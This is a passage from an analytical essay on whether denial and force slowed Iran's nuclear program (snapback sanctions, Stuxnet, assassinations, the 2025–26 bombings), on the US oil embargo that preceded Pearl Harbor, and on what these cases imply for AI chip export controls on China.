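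The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020 and declared the sanctions restored from that September (United Nations, 2020). Most of the Council, including Britain and France, replied that Washington had given up this right when it left the agreement, so by withdrawing the United States had lost a means of pressuring Iran as well as a means of rewarding it.

On August 28, 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure to restore UN sanctions. They offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran signed an inspection arrangement with the IAEA on September 9, but the Europeans thought it insufficient, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Iran then declared the arrangement void. Russia and China deny that the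 sanctions are legally in force. China buys most of Iran's exported oil, so the restored sanctions probably added little to the economic pressure from existing American sanctions.

The threat of snapback had given European governments some influence, but they could carry it out only once. *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026) reports that sanctions relief was still among Iran's aims in the 2026 talks, so sanctions had not lost all their bargaining value. But Iran has seen one U.S. president cancel relief that another had granted, and now has reason to demand more relief in advance. Lifting the UN sanctions again would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

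## Iran: sabotage, killings and bombing

Besides restricting what Iran could buy, Israel and the United States sabotaged and later bombed its enrichment plants, and Israel killed scientists who worked on its nuclear program. These attacks reduced Iran's capacity to make a bomb, but several also made it harder for outsiders to see what Iran was doing. If other governments can't tell whether Iran has started building a bomb, they have little time to react even if building one takes a year.

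### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that took over the industrial controllers running the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. No government has admitted making it, but The New York Times reported the following January that Israel and the United States had built it together. According to that account, which Schneier summarizes in *More Stuxnet News*, Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. One part of the program sent centrifuges spinning wildly, while another played back recordings of the plant's normal readings so that the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Like the altered goods that the CIA fed to Soviet buyers, Stuxnet caused damage that its victim could mistake for poor workmanship.

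The first outside evidence of damage came from IAEA cameras. Iran normally replaced up to 10% of its centrifuges a year, or about 800 of the 8,700 then installed, according to Zetter (2011). The footage showed workers replacing them much faster, and later estimates ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 in a few months. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) put the number at about 1,000, in late 2009 or early 2010. They called their assessment preliminary and said only that Stuxnet could have caused the failures, since Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke without sabotage.

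The figure therefore includes all the machines that Iran replaced, whether or not Stuxnet destroyed them. At the normal rate, about 400 would have failed in six months anyway, so Stuxnet would account for about 600. Even 1,000 IR-1s could do only about 800 units of enrichment work a year, roughly a sixth of what one bomb requires starting from natural uranium. The breakages also used up maraging steel bellows, which Iran found hard to replace.

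Other analysts doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concluded that it produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. By the institute's figures, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran. Her reasons, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, are that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants and could make progress quietly while the rest of the world believed the program had suffered a major setback.

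A growing stockpile doesn't prove that the worm had no effect, and Barzashka accepts that the stockpile might have grown faster without it. Her claim about quiet progress is hard to reconcile with the heavy sanctions that followed in 2010 and 2012. Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's work at one plant by a few months. Outsiders could still see as much of the program as before, because the inspectors and their cameras stayed. Stuxnet may also have reduced the risk of war for a time. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials hoped the operation would persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz.

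### Killings and explosions

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four men connected with the nuclear program. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010 and took charge of Iran's atomic energy agency three months later. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. The killings did not stop Iran from installing thousands more centrifuges by 2013. Their effect on bomb design is harder to judge because American intelligence agencies and the IAEA think Iran halted its warhead work in 2003, so there may have been little left to delay.

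A second round of attacks began in July 2020, when an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iranian officials soon said they would build a replacement inside the mountains nearby. On November 27 an ambush outside Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old weapons project. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections under the 2015 agreement unless sanctions relief came soon. Conservatives had drafted the law before the killing. President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it, but the killing made that much harder.

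On April 11, 2021, another explosion cut the power to the underground halls at Natanz and damaged a large number of centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, and began that week. Rouhani called this an answer to the attack. Iran had other motives too, since 60% uranium gave it something to bargain with in the talks on reviving the 2015 agreement, which had just opened in Vienna. But the timing strongly suggests that the sabotage influenced the decision. Iran made the new material in a smaller plant above ground, with advanced centrifuges that the explosion had not reached.

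That June, an attack on a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts also damaged IAEA cameras. Iran removed the remaining cameras and did not let inspectors replace them for months. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when the new law took effect, and says it cannot provide information on how many centrifuges Iran has.

The attacks of 2020 and 2021 therefore look poor on both counts. They delayed enrichment by months, but as a result outsiders lost sight of centrifuge production and Iran started making uranium close to weapons grade. American sanctions were also partly responsible, because the Iranian law was a response to them. But it was only after the April 2021 explosion that Iran made any of the 60% uranium that worried Israel and the United States in 2025.

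### Iraq after Osirak

Israel had attacked a nuclear program before, on June 7, 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished, French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied the aftermath using Iraqi documents and interviews with scientists from the program. She argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited for this, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. Some Iraqi officials wanted the option of a bomb, but the program had no clear orders and only a modest budget.

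After the raid, Saddam Hussein gave it both. Iraq set out to enrich uranium in secret, mainly by an old method that uses huge magnets to separate atoms by weight. Other countries had abandoned this method, so few exporters watched for it. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who later defected, said on American television in 2003 that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and spending from $400 million to $10 billion. Former colleagues have called Hamza unreliable, so his numbers may be too high. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without finding the secret program. They discovered its size only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

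Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route, but finds that Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon by 1991. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with Osirak intact. It was at war with Iran and might have started a secret program anyway. The raid destroyed one reactor, which France never rebuilt, but the larger program that followed stayed hidden for a decade.

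Iran in 2025 had much more to rebuild with than Iraq did in 1981. It had thousands of trained people, its own centrifuge industry and a large stock of enriched uranium. Israeli intelligence also knew Iran's program far better than anyone had known Iraq's, which made secrecy harder for Iran.

### The bombing of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the visit never took place because Israel began bombing that morning.

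Over 12 days, Israel and the United States, which joined on June 22, destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The attacks also ruined the plants at Isfahan that turned uranium into gas for centrifuges and back into metal. The IAEA counts seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, out of 22 that Iran had declared. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi.

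The bombing left Iran's most dangerous material unaccounted for. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, thinks that more than 200 kilograms are in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, told Congress that those tunnels were too deep to destroy. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* that American forces had therefore concentrated on collapsing the entrances.

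Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium, so a small hidden centrifuge hall would be enough. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that some centrifuges probably survived. A state could also make a crude bomb directly from 60% uranium, though it would be large and unwieldy.

Before the attack, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated about nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Unlike breakout time, these estimates include the time needed to build the weapon. They imply that destroying nearly all of Iran's known enrichment capacity delayed a bomb by three to nine months.

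The loss of monitoring was much larger. Murphy reports that inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the bombing began. The IAEA then withdrew its staff for their safety, and on July 2 Iran suspended cooperation by law. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrances at Isfahan. It asked to check the uranium there, and Iran refused.

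### The war of 2026

The second attack came while the United States and Iran were still negotiating.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 17 and 26 | American and Iranian officials hold indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on inspections |
| February 28 | Israel and the United States attack and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei |
| April 7–8 | Pakistan helps to arrange a ceasefire |
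| June 17 | Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian sign a memorandum to end the war |
| July 7 | The war resumes |
| September 9 | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the UN Security Council |
| October | Talks stall under an American naval blockade, and Trump rejects a seven-day ceasefire |

Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the government survived. Although Trump had given Iran's nuclear program as a main reason for the war, American forces mostly hit conventional military targets and the leadership. Israel struck a uranium-processing plant, the entrances to the underground plant at Natanz, and a site where Iran was burying a chamber that it could have used to test explosives for a nuclear bomb. Iran also reported several attacks on the grounds of its nuclear power station at Bushehr, one of which damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor.

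After two months of war, American intelligence agencies still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The bombing in 2025 had left few nuclear targets that aircraft could destroy easily. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the program, told Reuters that Iran still had all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew, and probably kept it too deep for American bombs to reach. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the war had still reduced the danger, because Iran had lost the air defenses that might have protected a rush to a bomb.

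*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes the terms the two governments agreed on in June, which postponed the hardest questions. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons. Both sides agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. They left the future of enrichment to a final agreement, due within 60 days. In return, the United States promised to end all its sanctions and to allow oil sales in the meantime.

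These terms do not suggest that force had made Iran much more willing to concede. In March Iran had demanded reparations and the closure of American bases in the Persian Gulf, which was more than it had asked for before the war. By June Trump had moved from demanding a permanent ban on enrichment to demanding a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one. Trump still wanted the diluted uranium to leave the country, and Iran wanted to keep it. Vice President JD Vance said the two sides would discuss inspections within days, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites.

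The ceasefire broke down before negotiators could resolve any of this. Two weeks after the deal, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) reports that the war fully resumed on July 7 and that the fighting was largely about control of the strait.

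### What outsiders could see by December

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China, Russia and Niger voted against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. The board had put off this step several times since June 2025 to give Iran time to cooperate, according to a UK government statement (2026). The vote probably added little pressure, because the old UN sanctions had already returned and Russia and China could veto new ones.

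The agency was more worried about the new plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 13, in which the IAEA said it still did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held any uranium. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels at Isfahan, near some of the uranium enriched to 60%. Iran told the agency in February that the plant had been attacked, but no outside party has confirmed this.

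A second site, Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz, has drawn attention because it lies an estimated 80 to 100 meters down in granite. Iran began building the complex after the 2020 explosion. American and Israeli officials say Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges there, according to RFE/RL's *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*. In July, however, Trump had said of such a move, "They may have, we don't have it on record." Iran says it will use the site to assemble centrifuges. Hilotin's *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* reported in September that building work there had sped up. The Institute for Science and International Security considers it a possible place to make parts, assemble centrifuges and enrich uranium.

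American intelligence agencies may know more than the inspectors do. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March that the agencies had high confidence they knew where Iran's nuclear material was. Grossi warned a few days later that Iran could be using decoy canisters. Satellites can show trucks outside a tunnel but cannot measure the uranium inside. Inspectors can also produce evidence that other governments accept, whereas those governments may distrust intelligence from the countries bombing Iran.

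In PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for inspectors' lack of access would reverse cause and effect. He was partly right. Inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants because of the bombing, and any report on what survived would help an attacker choose new targets. Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. But Iran had shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops four years before the bombing, and as of June 2026 it had also kept them away from undamaged facilities, apart from a visit to Bushehr.

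Iran hardened its conditions during November. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) reports that Iran would keep inspectors out of the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said the IAEA could not demand inspections unless it condemned the attacks. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026), he also said Iran had no objection in principle to inspectors returning to all its sites. Iran also refused to discuss its nuclear program with Washington until the war formally ended, and wanted reparations, an end to the blockade and the release of its frozen money.

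Iran's position had not changed in early December. According to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, that the supreme leader had not authorized talks, and that Iran would rebuild its damaged plants with its own experts.

### Whether force bought years

The case for force rests mainly on the bombing of June 2025. At the start of that year Iran had about 20,000 installed centrifuges and was making more 60% enriched uranium every month. By the end of June it had no known working enrichment plant. The annual American threat assessment in March 2026 gave no sign that enrichment had resumed. If Iran has not enriched elsewhere in secret, the bombing has stopped production for almost a year and a half, longer than the three to nine months in the intelligence estimates. But those estimates are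 of how long Iran would take after deciding to build a bomb, and there is no verified evidence that it has decided to.

The killings may have added to the delay. David Albright, who has followed the program for decades, thinks they made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He accepts that bombing can't wipe out knowledge, but Arab News quotes him as saying that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". Designing a bomb takes practical experience that a successor can't get from documents. Grossi, by contrast, stresses that Iran retains capabilities and knowledge that no strike can remove. Both could be right, since a program can lose several years of experience and still recover.

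Fear of another attack may also hold Iran back. Amir Ali Abolfath, an Iranian commentator, warned that if Iran tried to build a bomb, its enemies would find out and destroy its infrastructure before it could finish. This fear deters Iranian leaders only while they expect a bomb effort to be detected, so it weakens if they start to think a hidden plant would be safe.

The argument that force strengthened Iran's motive to build a bomb rests on what Iranians now say in public. For two decades officials cited Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and few openly called for a bomb. Khamenei is now dead. By October 2026 a member of parliament's national security committee was arguing that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and should build one. Another lawmaker suggested that a test might come soon. Mohsen Rezaei, who runs the Supreme National Security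 Council, would not rule it out. In November he said that no enriched material would leave the country, as Reuters' *Iran will not allow enriched nuclear material to leave the country* (2026) reported.

One supporter of building a bomb pointed to North Korea. Trump had said of its leader, Kim Jong Un, "When people have 11 nuclear missiles, it's nice to get along." Iranian leaders already had reason to distrust disarmament deals because of Libya's experience, and the killing of their own supreme leader two days after a round of talks gave them a stronger reason.

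Still, open calls for a bomb don't show that Iran has decided to build one. Lawmakers don't control the program, and officials might make such threats to improve Iran's position in talks. Mohammad Mokhber, a senior adviser to the new supreme leader, said on October 19 that a country with the Strait of Hormuz did not need an atomic bomb, because closing the strait affects billions of people. Some of the interest in a bomb also predates the bombing. Kamal Kharazi, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, said in 2024 that Iran might review its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened.

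Even a small rise in motive could outweigh a short delay. With the invented numbers from the earlier comparison of delay and added danger, a six-month delay lowers the summed risk over 30 years by 0.2 percentage points. A rise in the later yearly risk from 0.5% to about 0.508% would cancel that. But the example assumes that the target eventually gets the weapon. The bombing will have achieved far more than a six-month delay if it keeps Iran from ever building one. If Iran would never have built a bomb without the attacks, they may have created the risk that it will.

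The outcome depends heavily on the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. While it was in declared plants, inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had started to enrich it to weapons grade. Now Iran might be able to do so unobserved, if it has enough working centrifuges. A third attack would also be harder to plan. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that the IAEA had visited regularly, but no inspector has ever entered the plant at Isfahan that now worries the agency.

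## When denial provokes war: the embargo on Japan, 1940–41

The United States froze Japan's assets in July 1941 and stopped selling it oil, and on December 7 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. A state that expects an embargo to weaken it has a reason to fight while it still can. Here the attacker was the target of denial, unlike in Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed to hold back its nuclear program.

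### The logic of fighting early

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is that the settlement may not last. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and no higher authority can hold it to a promise not to.

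Suppose two states, one of which is weakening, dispute something worth one point a year, and each values next year's points at 90% of this year's. Holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 points. The weakening state has a 50% chance of winning a war now and would lose one point from fighting whether it won or not, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 points.

If the weakening state waits, its chance of winning falls to 20% next year. A war would then be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point to it, so its rival could keep the peace by offering just 1 point. Even if the rival gives up the whole prize for the first year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 points, so the weakening state attacks now. If its chance of winning fell only to 45%, waiting could be worth as much as 4.15 points, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

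In general, the weakening state attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its rival's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the weakening state's cost of war, and δ is the value it puts on next year relative to this year. The weakening state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. It may not expect an invasion, and neither side has misjudged the other.

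An embargo differs from Fearon's model because the denier causes the target's decline and can stop it by selling again. A deal should therefore be easier to reach, but the two sides may still fail to reach one if the target doubts that sales would continue or if the denier demands too much in return for resuming them.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has built a theory of war around such doubts. Liberals usually expect trade to bring peace because war would interrupt it, while realists expect dependence on trade to make states feel vulnerable. Copeland told Bloomberg in *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025) that either can happen, depending on the trade a state expects. A state that depends heavily on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects them to continue, but has a reason to fight if it expects to lose them.

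Copeland tested this on 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991. In his review in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, Benjamin Fordham objects that the sample leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. The sample therefore can't show how often a cut-off leads to war. Monteiro and Debs complain that the theory doesn't explain where expectations about trade come from. This is less of a problem for embargoes, because the supplier's decisions about licenses largely shape what the target expects.

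### From aviation fuel to all oil

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its navy ran on imported oil. *From the 1941 Freeze of Japanese Assets to a De Facto Embargo* (An Jaeik, 2024, in Korean) reports that Japan imported about five million kiloliters of oil a year in the late 1930s, or some 30 million barrels. It cites two estimates for 1938, which put the American share at 71% of imports and 73% of total demand.

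Washington tightened its controls over 20 months.

| Date | American measure | What Japan could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| December 1939 | Asks oil companies to withhold know-how for making aviation gasoline | All fuels |
| July 1940 | Requires licenses for machine tools, the best scrap metal and aviation gasoline of 87 octane or more | Lower-octane gasoline, crude oil, other scrap |
| October 1940 | Stops sales of all iron and steel scrap | Most oil |
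| July 26, 1941 | Freezes Japanese assets | Only what officials let it pay for |
| August 1, 1941 | Bans aviation fuel and caps other oil products at prewar levels | Some oil on paper, almost none in practice |

The early fuel controls were easy to get around. American military aircraft used 100-octane gasoline, and Japan could still buy 86-octane fuel. American officials also noticed that Japanese buyers were mixing aviation fuel into ordinary fuel and separating it in Japan. Japan's imports of ordinary gasoline more than doubled in 1940, and its total oil imports rose by about a fifth.

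In July 1940 Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, proposed going much further by stopping all oil shipments, but Sumner Welles of the State Department warned that this could drive Japan to war with Britain. President Roosevelt shared that fear. In a letter to his wife that November, quoted by the Mises Institute, he wrote that Japan might be "driven by actual necessity to a descent on the Dutch East Indies", the oil-rich colony that is now Indonesia.

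American studies in the spring of 1941 reached the same conclusion. They estimated that Japan had stored enough oil for about two years of war, and that its only choice if it lost its imports would be to seize the Dutch fields. They also found that Japan already refined oil so well that a ban on aviation gasoline alone was pointless.

In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, a French colony from which it could threaten the Dutch East Indies, British Malaya and the Philippines. Roosevelt agreed to freeze Japanese assets, which Time magazine portrayed as an economic threat, but he told his cabinet that he did not want to strangle Japan yet. He wanted a rope around its neck that he could tighten at any time.

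After the freeze, a Japanese importer who wanted American oil needed an export license and the release of frozen money to pay for it. A committee of three officials, led by Dean Acheson of the State Department, controlled the money. By August 16, Japanese buyers had applied for $2.1 million worth of oil and had licenses for $180,000 of it, but the committee was withholding the money even for the licensed oil. Britain and the Dutch imposed similar restrictions. Together the freezes cut off about three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade and 88% of its imported oil.

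Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended this. Irvine Anderson blamed confusion among government departments, and Jonathan Utley argued that Acheson acted on his own. An rejects both explanations, noting that Welles told Acheson to leave the applications unanswered and told the president two days later that they were on hold. When the Japanese ambassador complained on August 28, Roosevelt said that Japan could buy oil within its quota, but he did nothing to make that possible.

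Roosevelt probably knew and accepted what was happening, as An argues. But he had approved the quota on July 31, which suggests he hadn't yet decided on a permanent embargo. One State Department official had proposed halting trade for two weeks and then exchanging limited amounts of American oil for Japanese silk, but the trade never resumed.

### Japan's decision

According to JACAR, Japan's official archive of Asian historical records, the freeze spread fear within the army that the country would run out of resources. Estimates of how long its fuel would last ranged from 18 months to two years, and Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) notes that heavier fighting would have used it up sooner.

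Japan first tried to negotiate. On August 8 it proposed a meeting between Roosevelt and its prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe. An thinks the proposal persuaded American leaders that the pressure was working without provoking an attack. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, Acheson believed that no rational Japanese could think an attack on the United States "could result in anything but disaster for his country".

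On September 6 Japanese leaders agreed to prepare for war if talks had not succeeded by early October. Konoe resigned in October, and General Hideki Tojo replaced him. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in China. Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered with terms that included Japan's withdrawal from all of Indochina and China. On December 1 Japan's leaders approved war. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering with its plan to seize the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia.

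Japan's situation closely fits the logic of preventive attack. It could fight in December 1941 with full storage tanks, but two years later it might barely have been able to move its fleet. Copeland estimates that the embargo was making Japan about 20% weaker each year. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars as behind preemptive attacks, which states launch to gain the advantage of striking first. Japan had both motives, since it was growing weaker and its plan depended on surprise.

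### Whether the embargo caused the war

Japan was expanding long before the embargo. It had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, and its leaders decided to enter southern Indochina more than three weeks before the freeze. Japan and the United States wanted incompatible orders in East Asia that diplomacy could not reconcile, An concludes. The Japanese army had also staked its position at home on winning in China. According to an assessment quoted by Defense Media Network, the army would prefer to "go down fighting a major power" if it failed there.

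Who led Japan also mattered. Fordham points out that assassinations had helped to leave the country with uncompromising leaders, many of whom expected to lose the war they chose. Other leaders might have accepted a humiliating deal. Japan also had a reason to hurry besides oil, because the huge naval building program that the US Congress had approved in 1940 would soon have left it far behind at sea, whether or not it had fuel.

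Copeland puts more of the blame on Washington. He says that Japan offered major concessions and that Roosevelt came close to a deal three times but broke off the talks each time. In his view, Roosevelt wanted to draw Japan south so that it would not attack the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. That motive would explain why the two sides never reached a deal, but it is hard to reconcile with Roosevelt's warning to his cabinet in July that an oil embargo could spread war across the Pacific.

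The embargo probably explains the timing of the war better than it explains the underlying conflict. Japan's ambitions in China had put it at odds with the United States for years, but losing its oil imports put pressure on it to act before its reserves ran out.

The United States also had good reason to refuse to fuel a likely enemy. Vice President Henry Wallace warned in May 1941 that Japan might use American supplies in a war against the United States. But Japan had been stockpiling for years before Washington stopped selling, and it captured the Dutch oil fields in early 1942. The embargo would have limited Japan's fighting power much more if the Allies had been able to defend those fields.

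### Whether a partial embargo would have worked

The partial embargo that the United States maintained for the year before the freeze did not deter Japan from signing an alliance with Germany and Italy or moving troops into Indochina. But Japan did not attack the United States during that year. A 1941 U.S. State Department memorandum described what Washington had done while oil was still flowing to Japan, including helping to strengthen Singapore's defenses and sending more aid to China.

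The quota Roosevelt approved on July 31 might have left Japan with less oil for war but still something to lose by attacking. That dependence might have given Washington leverage, as South Korea's need for American loans and protection did in the 1970s. A quota would almost certainly not have made Japan leave China, where its army had been fighting for four years, but it might have delayed the attack by some months. By early 1942 Japanese leaders would have seen the German advance fail outside Moscow, and they might have been less willing to join a war that Germany no longer seemed sure to win.

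### Why oil is different from know-how

A navy burns its oil, so an embargo leaves it with less each month. But a country that can't get foreign know-how keeps the machines and skills it has, and often keeps improving them, though more slowly. It falls behind over years, more like the state in the example whose chance of winning drops from 50% to 45%. It also has time to build a substitute, as India did with its rocket engine.

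Japan could also solve an oil shortage by conquest, because it could seize wells and put them back into production, but an invader can't easily capture the skills of another country's engineers. The embargo on Japan included both kinds of denial. The 1939 request to withhold refining know-how and the 1940 licensing of machine tool exports led to protests and stockpiling, while the loss of oil led to war in just over four months.

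The case is still relevant to technology denial when the target depends on a steady supply of something it cannot make, several suppliers stop selling at once, and the target sees no acceptable way to restore the supply. A sudden cut-off of fuel, parts or chips fits these conditions better than a refusal to share designs.

### China, chips and Taiwan

Critics have often compared American controls on sales of advanced chips to China with the oil embargo. *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, published in the Washington Examiner in October 2022, supported the new controls but warned that they raised the danger of war. A year later, the investor Ray Dalio said that "Chips is like oil back then", according to Fortune (2023). Ford's *Rode to war* accused the Biden administration of repeating Roosevelt's missteps.

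Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei, argues in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that controls that push China to make its own advanced chips weaken its reason to leave Taiwan alone. The most advanced chips come from TSMC, a company in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war would probably destroy TSMC's factories, so China has a reason to avoid one as long as it needs those chips. Thompson also thinks China has benefited from waiting because its military and industrial advantages grow each year. If the United States were about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, China would do better to act sooner.

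In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), Thompson adds that China could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles, without invading. Japan went to war partly to get oil, but China would attack to cut off the United States' supply of chips. Thompson would therefore sell China advanced chips and let its companies order from TSMC, while tightening controls on chipmaking equipment.

Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), also considers how equipment controls could help deter China by prolonging its reliance on imported chips. This is almost the reverse of the Japanese case, since dependence on imports would restrain China as long as it expected to be able to keep buying them. But China would have little reason to trust a supplier that was deliberately keeping it dependent.

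Copeland thinks an attack on Taiwan is very unlikely, though his own theory might seem to support the critics. He reasons that China needs foreign trade to keep its economy growing and its population content, and that a war would bring heavy sanctions. He favors keeping the chip restrictions but worries about a broader break in trade, which he says could shrink China's economy by 15% to 17%. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that the island's chip industry gives China only a weak incentive to invade.

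Copeland distinguishes between chips and trade as a whole. In 2025 he estimated that China still bought 70% to 75% of its semiconductors abroad, mostly from Taiwan and other Asian suppliers, so it had not lost access to chips as Japan had lost access to oil. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the 2022 controls. That is weak evidence of safety, since American officials were also reassured by Japan's restraint in August 1941, but it does suggest that the controls did not give China a deadline like Japan's.

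Nuclear weapons are another large difference between China's position and Japan's. Fearon, whose model explains preventive war, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not let one nuclear power safely disarm or invade another. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less to fear from falling behind than Japan had. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so China might attack if it wrongly thought the United States was about to gain that ability.

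Much also depends on how fast AI changes the balance of power. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His case for strict controls assumes that AI will become transformative within two or three years, according to ICLE, an American research center. If he is right, a chip embargo would deny China the most, but China would also face a sudden decline, which is when Fearon's model predicts an attack. If the change takes ten years or more, China will probably have time to build its own chip industry. It would then have much less reason to attack, and the controls would have much less effect.

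## What the record implies for AI chips and models

Companies train and run AI models on specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep China from buying the best chips or the machines it would need to make its own. The U.S. government has tightened the rules several times and has also reversed its decisions on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200.

| Date | American rule |
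|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Lowers the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had modified for China |
| December 2024 | Adds more tools and high-bandwidth memory, and lists 140 more companies |
| January 2025 | Sets up worldwide licensing of AI chips, which the Trump administration says in May it will not enforce |
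| April–August 2025 | Blocks the H20, then allows it again in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales |
| January 2026 | Allows sales of the more powerful H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies |

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI. The 2025 and 2026 rules mostly concern who may buy or rent American AI chips.

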